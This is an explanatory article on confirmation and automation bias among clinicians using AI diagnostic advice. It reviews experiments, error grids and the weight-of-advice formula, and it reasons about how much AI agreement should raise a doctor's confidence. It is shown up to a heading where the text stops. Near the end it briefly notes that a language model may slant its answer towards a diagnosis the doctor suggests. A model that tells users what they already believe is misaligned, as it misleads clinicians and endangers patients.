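# Confirmation bias in the use of AI outputs, and training against it

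## What confirmation bias and automation bias are, and how clinicians use AI advice

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weight or accept information more readily because it supports what one already believes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists described the first, and researchers on automated machinery the second, well before hospitals adopted artificial intelligence (AI). Both now affect everyday medicine because clinicians increasingly work with AI advice, meaning any output of an AI system offered to the person who makes the final decision, such as a diagnosis, a risk score, a marked image or a written answer. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal body, says the clinician's job is changing from decision-maker to reviewer. Clinicians used to write the diagnosis or the letter from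 scratch, and now they accept, reject or revise a draft. This arrangement depends on people reviewing carefully and consistently, which AHRQ doubts they always do.

Suppose a doctor reviews a small child's risk factors for recurrent middle ear infection and judges the risk to be low. An AI system working from the same data also returns "low risk". The doctor feels more confident and plans no follow-up, but the child goes on to have repeated infections. This case is invented, but Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave the same task to eleven physicians in Sweden, who almost never changed a wrong diagnosis once the AI advice had matched it.

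Several habits of mind could lead to this outcome. The doctor may have welcomed the advice because it matched the first judgment, the one made before seeing any AI advice. The doctor might have accepted any answer the system gave. Or the doctor may have been set on "low" regardless, in which case the advice made no difference. The mistake in the child's file looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, a warning not to trust the AI too much doesn't help a doctor who would have ignored its advice anyway.

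### Confirmation bias

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms of confirmation bias as background to an experiment with pathologists. One is selective search, in which a clinician who suspects a disease asks the questions and orders the tests that could support the suspicion, and leaves out those that could refute it. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Mendel and colleagues in which 13% of the participating psychiatrists searched this way to support an earlier hypothesis, which made a wrong diagnosis more likely.

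Clinicians can weigh evidence selectively even when they have all of it. *Flaws in Clinical Reasoning* (2011), an article on diagnostic error, describes an interpreter of test results who overemphasises the findings that support the original diagnosis. A clinician can treat AI advice in the same way, giving full credit to a system's output when it agrees with their diagnosis and finding fault with the same system when it conflicts. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, written for NHS staff, warns that a clinician may accept advice that agrees with their view even when there is good reason to think the system is unreliable for that patient.

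In the third form, the clinician keeps the same diagnosis but becomes more confident in it. Rosbach and colleagues compare this to consulting a group of peers, which generally reduces bias but can strengthen a doctor's belief in a wrong hypothesis if a colleague affirms it. This form is easy to overlook because the diagnosis in the notes doesn't change. The harm comes later, when the more confident doctor sees no need for another test. Clinicians call this premature closure, which means ending the search at the first plausible diagnosis, and it is among the most common faults in diagnostic reasoning. Some rise in confidence is reasonable, because agreement from a competent, independent second reader is evidence. The rise is a bias when it exceeds what that evidence justifies.

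### Automation bias and its relatives

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the clinician misses a problem because the system did not detect it. For example, a radiologist who would have searched the whole mammogram without software might miss a small tumour because the software marked nothing. Clinicians whom Health Education England interviewed feared that, with tools that flag urgent cases, staff under pressure may come to read the absence of a flag as a sign of low risk. In a commission error, the clinician acts on wrong advice, for example by ordering a biopsy because the software marked a harmless shadow. Rosbach and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers planted false labels among AI-marked images of dividing cells, and the experts who checked the labels missed a significant number of the false ones.

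In automation bias, unlike confirmation bias, clinicians rely on advice because a machine produced it, whether or not it agrees with their first judgment. They may not have formed a first judgment at all. Health Education England links automation bias to time pressure and to low confidence in the task, as when a non-specialist reads a scan. AHRQ notes that hospitals often introduce AI tools to reduce clinicians' workload, and clinicians may then achieve that reduction by reviewing less carefully. AHRQ also lists automation complacency, a decline in attention while monitoring a system that is nearly always right. Complacency grows with the system's reliability, so a more reliable system may leave its users worse at catching the few errors that remain.

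Clinicians can also trust AI too little, and Health Education England distinguishes two forms of this. Aversion bias is scepticism towards AI despite strong evidence that it performs well, whether or not the output fits the clinician's own view. Rejection bias is dismissing advice without due thought because it contradicts that view. Rejection bias is the counterpart of confirmation bias, since both depend on whether the advice matches a prior belief, while automation bias and aversion bias depend on the advice coming from AI.

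Anchoring, in which the first value a person sees draws their later estimate towards it, is easy to confuse with confirmation bias and automation bias. A pathologist who would have put the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample at 40% might say 50% after seeing an AI estimate of 70%. This differs from confirmation bias because it needs no prior belief, and from automation bias because it needs no special trust in machines. The pathologist's own first estimate can also be the anchor, which keeps the final figure too close to that estimate and too far from the advice. Anchoring can therefore increase or reduce the influence of AI advice, depending on which number came first.

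Commitment bias is the habit of holding to one's first judgment regardless of advice. Rosenbacke uses the term for physicians who clung to a wrong initial diagnosis. It is so similar to confirmation bias that a single decision is seldom enough to tell them apart. If the AI advice in the ear case were changed to "high risk", a doctor with automation bias would switch to that answer. A doctor with commitment bias would stay at "low", and one with confirmation bias probably would too, after finding some reason to discount the advice. The difference between these last two appears when the AI agrees with the doctor, because agreement makes a doctor with confirmation bias surer or ends the search, but changes nothing under pure commitment bias. Real doctors seldom show just one of these biases, and *Flaws in Clinical Reasoning* acknowledges that the biases it lists overlap considerably.

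### Three ways of meeting AI advice

How much each bias can affect a decision depends partly on when the clinician sees the advice. Some clinicians consult AI after making their own assessment. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (2025), an interview study on skin cancer detection, found highly experienced clinicians who used AI for a second opinion in the few cases where they were still unsure. Some saw it as highly authoritative because of the number of images it drew on, while others considered it closer to a less expert colleague.

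This order gives some protection against automation bias, since the clinician has already examined the case. Health Education England favours a stricter version in which the clinician records an opinion before the AI output appears and then records whether that opinion has changed. The same order leaves the most room for commitment bias and rejection bias, because the clinician now has a settled view to defend. It does not remove confirmation bias either. The physicians in Rosenbacke's study had all given a diagnosis before they saw any advice, and advice that agreed with them still reassured them when they were wrong.

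In the second arrangement, the advice appears alongside the clinician's own reading, as a mark on the scan or a suggestion on the screen while the patient is still talking. This leaves the most room for automation bias, and for anchoring if the advice is a number, because the clinician may never form an independent view. Health Education England warns that a superficially reasonable prediction, shown early, can stop clinicians from looking for contrary evidence. It also expects more confirmation bias when advice and ordinary findings appear together, because a clinician can pick out the findings that the advice supports and pass over the rest. These claims are based on interviews and a reading of the literature; experiments on the order of presentation provide more exact evidence.

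It is also hard to tell afterwards which bias was at work, or whether any was. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians saw diagnostic suggestions during consultations with simulated patients. The suggestion was wrong in 51 consultations, and the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of them (57%). In other consultations, the software produced suggestions that the physicians never saw. Those suggestions were wrong in 47 consultations, and the physician made the same mistake in 19 of them (40%). The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant. Many of the matches may therefore have come from cases in which physicians and software make the same mistake independently.

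The third way is a conversation with a large language model, a system that generates text in reply to what the user types. The clinician describes the patient, often names a suspected diagnosis, reads the answer and asks something further. This gives the most opportunity for selective search, because the user chooses which findings to mention, what to ask about them and when to stop. A doctor who suspects a viral infection can ask whether the rash fits one or what else might cause such a rash, but only the second question invites an alternative. If the doctor leaves out a finding, the model cannot count it against the diagnosis. The stated suspicion may also shape the answer, so that the model's agreement partly repeats the doctor's own view. Automation bias can still occur, since clinicians can accept a fluent written answer without checking it, just as they can a mark on a scan, but a conversation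 gives their prior beliefs more opportunities to influence the result.

### The error grid

To count these kinds of mistakes, researchers need categories that don't require guessing what the clinician was thinking. They usually use a grid that sorts cases by whether the clinician's first judgment was right and whether the AI advice was right. Jussupow and colleagues published the original grid in 2021 with numbered cells, and Rosenbacke named the errors. In those names, "confirmation" means the advice matched the first judgment, "conflict" means it didn't, and "true" or "false" refers to whether the advice was right.

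| | AI advice right | AI advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First judgment right** | Agreement. Normally no error follows. | Conflict. A clinician who switches to the advice makes a false conflict error. |
| **First judgment wrong** | Conflict. A clinician who does not follow the advice makes a true conflict error. | Agreement. A clinician who keeps the shared answer makes a false confirmation error. |

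The doctor in the ear case made a false confirmation error. If the system had returned "high risk" and the doctor had stayed with "low", that would have been a true conflict error. If the child's risk had really been low and the doctor had switched from "low" to the system's wrong "high", that would have been a false conflict error. Commitment bias and rejection bias lead naturally to true conflict errors, and automation bias to false conflict errors. False confirmation errors can occur with nearly all of the biases, so a count of them cannot by itself show that confirmation bias caused them.

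Errors can also occur in the top left cell, where the clinician and the advice are both right. In *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) pointed out that the clinician can still change to a wrong diagnosis. They named this a true confirmation error and found it in about 4% of the decisions in their own melanoma data, where they suspected that unrealistic explanations from the system might be the cause. They also argued for counting correct outcomes as well as errors in each cell, which makes eight outcomes in all. Error counts alone don't give the error rate, and 50 true conflict errors in 60 such conflicts is a much higher rate than 50 in 500. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), a study of doctors treating lung cancer, uses all eight outcomes.

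The two wrong-advice cells differ in what the clinician can notice at the time. In a conflict, the clinician has two answers, at least one of which must be wrong, and so has a reason to look again. When the answers agree, the clinician has no such reason, because a false confirmation looks exactly like two correct readings. Rosenbacke explains the difference with dual-process theory, in which disagreement prompts a shift from fast, intuitive thinking to slow, deliberate thinking and agreement does not, but the practical problem exists whether or not one accepts that theory.

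Ethicists have drawn opposite conclusions from this. In 2022, Kempt and Nagel proposed that a doctor who uses AI as a second opinion should consult another human when the two differ substantially, and need do nothing more when they agree. Jongsma and Sand replied that the burden of proof is the same in both situations, because both the doctor and the system can be wrong. Rosenbacke thinks the dispute depends on how often false confirmation occurs, which seems at least partly right. Kempt and Nagel's rule would do little harm if shared mistakes were very rare, but if they are common, it directs the extra scrutiny away from the cases that most need it.

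The grid has limits, some of which Rosenbacke acknowledges. It assumes the right answer is known, but doctors often have to work with "maybe", patients may have several diseases that obscure one another, and sometimes even the cause of a death remains uncertain. The grid also fits best when there are only two possible answers, such as melanoma or harmless mole. With two answers, a doctor and a system that are both wrong must have given the same answer, and a doctor who changes it must switch to the right one.

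Neither of these things holds when there are more than two possible diagnoses. A doctor may suspect pneumonia and the system may return heart failure when the patient has a clot in the lung. Both are wrong, but they do not agree, so there is no false confirmation. The disagreement gives the doctor a reason to look again, though choosing between the two answers will not help. When the suggestion was wrong in the simulated consultations, 22 of the 51 first diagnoses differed from it, but that difference alone does not show whether a diagnosis was correct or a separate mistake. Studies of open-ended diagnosis therefore have to record which wrong answer the doctor and the system each gave.

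## Do clinicians accept AI advice more readily when it matches their own view?

Clinicians report more trust in AI advice that matches their own view, and they tend to feel surer of a diagnosis when the AI's advice matches it. It is much less certain that agreement changes how much the advice influences them, partly because influence is hard to measure. A doctor who has settled on pneumonia and then reads "pneumonia" on the screen accepts the advice by doing nothing, whereas accepting "heart failure" means giving up a conclusion. Counting accepted recommendations would therefore show higher acceptance of matching advice even if the doctor never looked at the screen.

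### Psychologists and triage advice

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied mental health professionals and psychology students familiar with assessment and triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care and of what kind). Each participant made a preliminary diagnosis from a written description of a patient, then saw a recommendation from a mock AI system. Participants said they trusted the recommendation more and were more inclined to accept it when it matched their diagnosis. Those who claimed greater expertise were more sceptical of advice that differed from their own judgment.

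Bashkirova and Krpan concluded that practitioners do not fully trust or follow AI, and could therefore correct some faulty recommendations. The same scepticism would make them reject correct advice when their own diagnosis was wrong. It may be reasonable for practitioners to put some extra trust in advice that matches their own diagnosis, since good grounds for a diagnosis are also grounds to doubt a system that contradicts it.

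The experiment measured attitudes towards imaginary patients, and attitudes may not predict what clinicians do. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), participants, most of them nurses, gave incorrect recommendations lower trust ratings on average but still accepted half of them. Bashkirova and Krpan's experiment also relied on participants to report their own expertise. It appears in Prolific's *Confirmation Bias*, a list of research that used the company's online panel, which suggests that Bashkirova and Krpan recruited at least some participants there.

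Studies of actual choices partly support the finding on expertise. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images before and after seeing AI advice. When the advice conflicted with their first diagnosis, professors of ear medicine adopted it in 50 of 76 cases (66%) and senior trainees in 157 of 187 (84%). In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, experienced examiners were also more reluctant to trust the AI. That reluctance is sometimes useful. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reports that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

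Clinicians' willingness to accept conflicting advice varies widely between studies, however. Across all levels of experience in the ear study, clinicians adopted it in 395 of 499 cases (79%), and 379 of those 395 final diagnoses were correct. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper and colleagues, 2025), dermatologists whose first diagnosis was wrong followed correct AI advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). The ear study's percentage also includes cases where the advice was wrong, but the gap is too large for that to explain. If clinicians do prefer advice that matches their own view, the strength of the preference must depend heavily on the task, the system and the people using it.

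### Pathologists and the weight of advice

When the answer is a number, a clinician can move part of the way towards the AI's advice, so researchers can measure the advice's influence more finely. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories use this percentage to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a molecular test, and an overestimate may lead to a false negative.

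The participants first estimated all 20 images alone. Two weeks later they saw the same images with estimates from a working AI model that detects and counts cells. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made large errors on others. As an explanation, the screen also showed coloured dots over the detected cells and pictures of the tumour cell and the non-tumour cell that the model had classified with the most confidence. In both rounds, half the images had a ten-second countdown and blurred after three-quarters of that time.

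To measure how far each person moved, Rosbach and colleagues used a standard formula for the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. Suppose a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 70% and the pathologist's final answer is 50%. The final answer is 10 points from the first and 20 from the AI's, so the weight is 10 ÷ 30, or about 0.33. A pathologist who stays at 40% has a weight of 0, and one who adopts 70% has a weight of 1. The average over all 560 judgments was 0.52, so on average the participants gave the AI's estimates about as much weight as their own first estimates.

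#### The slope of 0.61

For their main test of confirmation bias, Rosbach and colleagues selected 216 judgments in which the final answer was more than five points from the truth and the first estimate, the AI estimate and the final answer all erred in the same direction. For every extra 10 points between the AI estimate and the first estimate, the final answer ended about 6 points further from the AI estimate (a slope of 0.61). The researchers took this as a sign that experts accept wrong advice more readily when it resembles their own wrong estimate.

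The trouble is that the same slope would appear if the experts had no such preference. Take someone who gives all advice the same fixed weight, w, however near or far it is:

final = (1 − w) × first + w × AI

Subtracting the AI estimate from both sides gives:

final − AI = (1 − w) × (first − AI)

The final answer is always (1 − w) times as far from the advice as the first judgment was, or 0.61 times as far when w = 0.39. With this fixed weight, a person who starts at 40% and receives advice of 50% ends at 43.9%, about 6 points from the advice. If the advice is 70%, the same person ends at 51.7%, about 18 points from it. The final answer is closer to the 50% advice only because the first judgment was closer to it.

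Rosbach and colleagues define the outcome as final minus AI and the predictor as AI minus first, so a fixed weight w on the advice should produce a negative slope, −(1 − w), but they report +0.61. Read literally, that would mean that the experts overshot the advice, so that someone at 40% who received advice of 70% would end at about 88%. This fits neither the average weight of 0.52 nor the paper's own description of the result. One of the differences was probably reversed in the calculation or in print, so it makes most sense to read 0.61 as the size of the slope and ignore its sign.

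The slope's statistical significance (p < .001) shows only that the experts did not copy the AI estimate completely. A slope of zero would mean that they had adopted it completely, and a slope of one that they had ignored it. Confirmation bias would require the experts to give the advice less weight the further it was from their own estimate, but a single straight line assumes the same weight at every distance. The relationship also isn't limited to shared mistakes. In an appendix, Rosbach and colleagues divided all 560 judgments by how wrong the final answer was. The slope was 0.52 for answers they counted as correct, 0.64 for minor errors and 0.49 for severe ones.

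#### The second analysis

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledged that people who ignored the advice, or gave it a fixed weight, could produce the same slope, so they ran a second analysis to test whether the weight itself changed. They classed advice as agreeing if it lay within 15 points of the first judgment and as conflicting otherwise. For each group, they estimated how strongly the final answer depended on the first judgment and on the AI's advice.

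| | Agreeing advice | Conflicting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the AI estimate (standard error) | 0.60 (0.17) | 0.43 (0.06) |
| Weight on the first judgment (standard error) | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.47 (0.05) |
| Average weight of advice, by the formula | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

This is the right kind of test, and the pattern matches what confirmation bias predicts. The AI estimate counted for more than the first judgment when the two were close, and for slightly less when they were far apart. But the weights on the AI differ by 0.17, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.18, assuming the two groups are independent. The difference could easily have arisen by chance, and Rosbach and colleagues report no test of it.

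The uncertainty is greatest in the agreeing group because the first judgment and the advice are always close together there, and the analysis can separate their influence only when they are some way apart. When the first judgment is 40% and the advice is 45%, for example, a final answer of 43% could have come from either.

The selection of judgments is a more serious problem, because it differed between the groups. Both groups included only cases in which the first judgment and the final answer were more than five points wrong. In the agreeing group, the AI also had to be more than five points wrong, in the same direction. In the conflicting group, it could be right. Suppose the true figure is 40%, a pathologist first says 70% and the AI says 42%. If the pathologist adopts the AI estimate, the final answer is within five points of the truth, so the case is excluded. If the pathologist moves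 only to 60%, the case stays in. The selection therefore excluded cases from the conflicting group when pathologists followed correct advice, but adopting the AI estimate never led to exclusion from the agreeing group. This would make pathologists appear to give conflicting advice less weight even if they treated all advice alike.

The formula can show an influence that didn't exist when the AI's estimate is close to the pathologist's first one. If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 42%, and two weeks later the pathologist looks again, ignores the AI and says 55%, the formula gives 15 ÷ 28, or 0.54, although the advice had no effect. In such cases, ordinary variation between readings pushes the measure towards 0.5. No group estimated the images twice without AI, so the size of this variation is unknown, and the difference between 0.55 and 0.49 is hard to interpret.

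Confidence was clearly higher in the agreeing group, but the two groups contain different images. Pathologists and AI are more likely to disagree about difficult images, and difficult images would leave a pathologist less confident regardless of the AI's advice. Since the participants also rated their confidence in the first round, the change in confidence on the same image would have been a better measure.

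The two-week gap made participants less likely to remember their answers, but it also meant that they may have had no view to defend when the AI estimate appeared. The experiment may therefore be better evidence of how experts combine an AI estimate with a fresh look than of confirmation bias in defending an earlier conclusion.

#### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues expected the countdown to strengthen confirmation bias because they thought hurried people rely more on what they already believe. Instead, the slope fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it. They suggested that automation bias takes over when time is short.

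The fixed-weight reading makes this result less surprising. A slope of 0.65 corresponds to a weight of 0.35, and a slope of 0.56 to a weight of 0.44, so hurried experts relied more on the AI. The average weight of advice calculated with the formula also rose under the countdown, from 0.49 to 0.55, a statistically significant increase. This fits an experiment with other users, cited by later researchers, in which participants rejected wrong AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds than when they had 10. The extra reliance under time pressure is therefore fairly credible, but it could occur without any prior confirmation bias.

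### When the experimenter decides whether the AI agrees

In the pathology experiment, whether the AI agreed with a participant depended on the images and on the participant's estimates. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment that Rosbach co-authored, avoided this by deciding in advance whether the AI would agree. It recruited 81 members of the public, most under 35. Each participant read eight descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A recorded voice, presented as an AI symptom checker, then gave a scripted recommendation that agreed with the participant's choice in four cases and conflicted with it in four. The participant then chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again. It made no difference whether the voice sounded human or mechanical.

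Participants changed their diagnosis in 148 of 324 cases (45.7%) when the AI's advice conflicted with it and in 4 of 324 (1.2%) when the advice matched it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues acknowledge that deference alone could explain this difference, since someone who always adopts the AI's answer will change their diagnosis only when the AI gives a different one.

They base their case for confirmation bias on changes in participants' confidence, which rose by 0.96 points after agreeing advice and fell by only 0.09 after conflicting advice. They argue that the rise and fall would have been about the same size if participants had responded equally to both. Participants also took longer to answer after conflicting advice, averaging 6.0 seconds compared with 2.7 after agreeing advice.

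The confidence figures don't quite support that conclusion. Participants who switched diagnoses rated their confidence in the new one, so the ratings don't show how far their confidence in the old one fell, though it presumably collapsed. Across the 148 switches, confidence in the new diagnosis was 0.24 points higher than it had been in the old one. This increase hides much of the effect of the conflicting advice. In the 176 cases where participants kept their diagnosis, confidence fell by 0.36. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues still found a gap of about one point when they repeated their analysis without the switches, but this excludes the cases in which conflicting advice had the most effect.

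The experiment shows that agreement itself raises confidence, because the cases that received agreeing advice were chosen at random. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite similar findings from experiments on numerical advice, where advice close to a person's first estimate made them more confident but barely changed the estimate. Clinicians may well react less strongly than the participants in the first experiment, who had no medical training to help them question either answer. Those participants also judged invented cases with no correct option, so the experiment cannot show whether their added confidence was misplaced.

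### Errors that the AI confirmed

Rosenbacke addressed the question by studying physicians' errors. The eleven physicians in the ear-infection experiment made 330 diagnoses. They judged each case first alone, then with AI advice, and then with AI advice plus an explanation, describing their reasoning aloud. Overall accuracy improved slightly with the AI, but more than two-thirds of all errors were false confirmations. Rosenbacke concluded from the interviews that the physicians seemed to trust the advice blindly in these cases, and named confirmation bias and commitment bias as the two main causes of error.

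The proportion is weak evidence of confirmation bias. In an invented example, a doctor judges 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 20 wrong, then sees advice from an AI that gets 16 wrong. Both are wrong on 12 of the same cases, because the same cases are hard for both. That leaves 8 cases in which only the doctor is wrong and 4 in which only the AI is wrong. The final errors then depend on how the doctor responds to conflicting advice.

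| What the doctor does with conflicting advice | True conflict errors | False conflict errors | False confirmation errors | Share falsely confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows it | 8 | 0 | 12 | 60% |
| Follows it half the time | 4 | 2 | 12 | 67% |
| Always follows it | 0 | 4 | 12 | 75% |

False confirmations make up most of the errors in every row, even though none of these doctors needs to prefer advice that matches their own view. The share is highest for the doctor who always defers to the AI, but it depends mainly on how often the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. If their errors were unrelated, they would share errors in only about 3 of the 100 cases, so a large share of false confirmations suggests that they struggle with the same patients.

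It is also unclear how much harm the AI does in these cases, because the doctor was already wrong before receiving its advice. The advice does harm if it keeps the doctor from reconsidering and catching the error. Measuring how often this happens would require comparing doctors who receive wrong advice that agrees with them to doctors who reconsider the same wrong diagnosis without advice. If, for example, the first group corrected 2% of their errors and the second group 15%, the agreement would account for the difference. This comparison was not possible in Rosenbacke's experiment, because all the physicians received the AI's advice when they reconsidered.

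The clinicians almost never changed a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, but this is hard to interpret because changing it would have meant choosing an answer that neither they nor the AI had proposed. Most people would need a new reason to do that, though it does happen occasionally. In the ear-image study, clinicians whose correct first diagnosis matched the AI's switched to an incorrect one in 33 cases.

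Rosenbacke then looked for the same errors in a larger dataset of 4,512 diagnoses by 109 clinicians who had used AI to help identify melanoma. The reanalysis again found many false confirmations, along with a significant increase in false conflict errors, in which clinicians switched to wrong advice. These switches cancelled out most of the benefit of the AI's corrections. The problem was more pronounced among the most experienced clinicians. The reanalysis makes it less likely that the pattern was unique to eleven physicians in Sweden, but it has the same limitation. The false conflict errors even suggest the opposite of confirmation bias, because a clinician with that bias would have found reasons to reject the advice. They are also hard to reconcile with Bashkirova and Krpan's finding that the people who claimed the most expertise were the most sceptical of conflicting advice.

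### Using AI for reassurance

Interviews and recordings of clinicians thinking aloud show more clearly how agreement affects them after they have made a decision. In interviews for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, clinicians often described AI as a "checker" or "validator" that they consulted after reaching a decision about a suspicious mole. Experienced clinicians typically relied on their own judgment, and some were wary of letting the AI influence it. The researchers questioned whether such clinicians were collaborating with AI at all.

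*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes similar behaviour during simulated treatment decisions, such as whether to give a patient fluids or drugs that raise blood pressure. Seven of the participants made 21 decisions with the AI and showed no sign that it had meaningfully influenced any of those decisions. When they engaged with a recommendation, they tended to criticise it without changing their own assessment. Agreement reassured some of them, and one said that it "made me feel better about that decision". More often, conflicting advice made them doubt a decision that they still didn't change, which is some evidence against the idea that clinicians take in only the advice they like.

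When clinicians agreed with AI information in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), it most often confirmed a plan they already had. For instance, a clinician who had decided against giving fluids felt reassured to see that most other clinicians had done the same. Cases in which a clinician had no plan and adopted the AI's were less common. In many other cases, participants agreed with the AI but denied that it had influenced them. These denials are hard to check because people don't always know what has reassured them.

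Clinicians may also become more confident simply because they have consulted another source. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial, 96% of clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own said its recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of possible diagnoses. The figure was almost the same (97%) among those who gave their own opinion first, although only they had stated a view that the AI could agree with.

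Clinicians can use an AI's explanations, as well as its advice, to support a view they already hold. Rosbach and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Wysocki and colleagues in which healthcare professionals used an AI prediction and an explanation of it to help decide whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. Participants used the explanations to justify their initial decisions but did not abandon those decisions when the explanations contradicted them. This is closer to confirmation bias in the strict sense than a count of shared errors is, because participants treated the same kind of evidence differently depending on which decision it supported. An explanation intended to help clinicians check the AI may instead give them more arguments for a decision they have already made.

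## Telling biased acceptance from reasonable acceptance

A doctor who becomes more confident in a diagnosis because an AI system agrees with it may be reasoning well. How much more confident the doctor should be depends on how accurate the doctor and the system are, and on how often they are wrong about the same patients.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and the doctor is right for 80% of patients and the AI for 85%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong about a patient the doctor has misjudged than about any other. They are then both right for 68% of patients (80% × 85%) and both wrong for 3% (20% × 15%). They therefore agree on 71% of patients, and the agreed diagnosis is right for 95.8% of these (68 ÷ 71).

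Independence is a strong assumption. An unusual rash can mislead both the doctor and the AI, and a system that learned from doctors' diagnoses may have learned their mistakes too. Suppose these shared sources of error raise the proportion of patients both misdiagnose to 10%, while the doctor's accuracy stays at 80% and the AI's at 85%.

| Out of 100 patients | Independent errors | Shared blind spots |
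|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 75 |
| Only the doctor wrong | 17 | 10 |
| Only the AI wrong | 12 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 10 |
| Agreed diagnoses that are right | 68 of 71 (95.8%) | 75 of 85 (88.2%) |
| Doctor's errors that the AI confirms | 3 of 20 (15%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Conflicts in which the AI is right | 17 of 29 (59%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

Agreement is still evidence when blind spots are shared, but it raises the chance of being right by about 8 percentage points instead of 16. A doctor who starts out 80% confident is reasoning correctly if agreement raises that to 88%, but is biased if it rises to 96%, because that treats correlated agreement as independent.

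The doctor might also make this mistake out of ignorance, because the overlap can't be inferred from the AI's accuracy figure. It looks more like confirmation bias if the doctor knows about the shared blind spots and uses them as a reason to discount only conflicting advice. The table shows that overlapping errors are a reason to give agreement less weight and conflicting advice more.

Errors can overlap even if the doctor and the AI never influence each other. Suppose 30 of the 100 patients are hard to diagnose. The doctor is wrong about 20 of them and the AI about 15, and neither makes any mistakes about the other 70. If their errors on the hard cases are independent, both will be wrong about 10 patients, which is the overlap in the right-hand column. Both will be right about only 5, so when they agree on a hard case, they are right one time in three. The doctor alone is right just as often,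 so the AI's agreement adds nothing on these patients, where the AI is right only half the time. The overall figure of 88.2% is much higher because it includes all 70 easy patients. A doctor who senses that a case is unusual therefore has less reason than usual to be reassured when the AI agrees.

It also matters which diagnosis the doctor and the AI agree on. Rosenbacke points out that when a disease is rare, most positive results can be wrong even if the AI is very accurate. For example, if 5% of people have a disease, an AI that detects 90% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones will flag 45 sick and 95 healthy people in every 1,000, so fewer than a third of its positive results are right. A doctor who suspects a rare disease should consider how rare it is before treating the AI's agreement as strong support.

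There is some evidence that physicians' and software's errors overlap in practice. In the simulated primary care consultations, physicians who never saw the software's suggestion made the same mistake as the software in 40% of the cases where it was wrong. If those physicians misdiagnosed 20% of all patients, for example, and their errors were independent of the software's, they would have made the same mistake in at most 20% of those cases, and probably fewer, because there are often many possible wrong diagnoses.

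### Trusting a system because it agrees

Agreement can also affect how much a doctor trusts the AI in general. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) argue in *Media Bias and Reputation* that people who don't know how good a news source is will reasonably judge it to be better when its reports fit what they already had grounds to expect. If a newspaper reports something very improbable, the story may be true, but the newspaper may also be unreliable.

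The same reasoning applies to a doctor with a new AI system. Suppose the system is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time), and the doctor is 80% sure of one of two diagnoses. A good system's answer would match the doctor's 74% of the time, and a poor system's 56%. A match therefore raises the probability that the system is good from 50% to 57%, while a mismatch lowers it to 37%, or to 25% if the doctor was 95% sure.

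The extra trust in matching advice that Bashkirova and Krpan found is therefore not in itself evidence of irrationality. An experiment would show bias only if participants' trust changed more than their own accuracy justified.

The argument works only if the doctor's confidence is justified. A doctor who is right 60% of the time but feels 95% sure will stop trusting good systems too quickly. A doctor who regularly mistakes one disease for another will most trust a system that makes the same mistake.

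Independent evidence can correct this, and Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts less bias in the news when consumers receive it. Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006) gives the examples of foreign wars, where the truth may take a long time to emerge, and weather forecasts, which anyone can check the next day. In clinical work, an emergency doctor may learn within hours that a diagnosis was wrong, while a radiologist may never hear what happened to the patient. Comparing several sources also helps, but the economist Panova notes that many people get their news from only one outlet, and a clinician may likewise have only one AI system for a given task.

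The source must also report independently of what its audience wants to hear. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, news firms slant their reports towards customers' beliefs to gain a reputation for quality, which makes agreement less informative. Similarly, if a doctor names a suspected diagnosis when consulting a language model, the answer may be slanted towards that diagnosis.

### The dispute over second opinions

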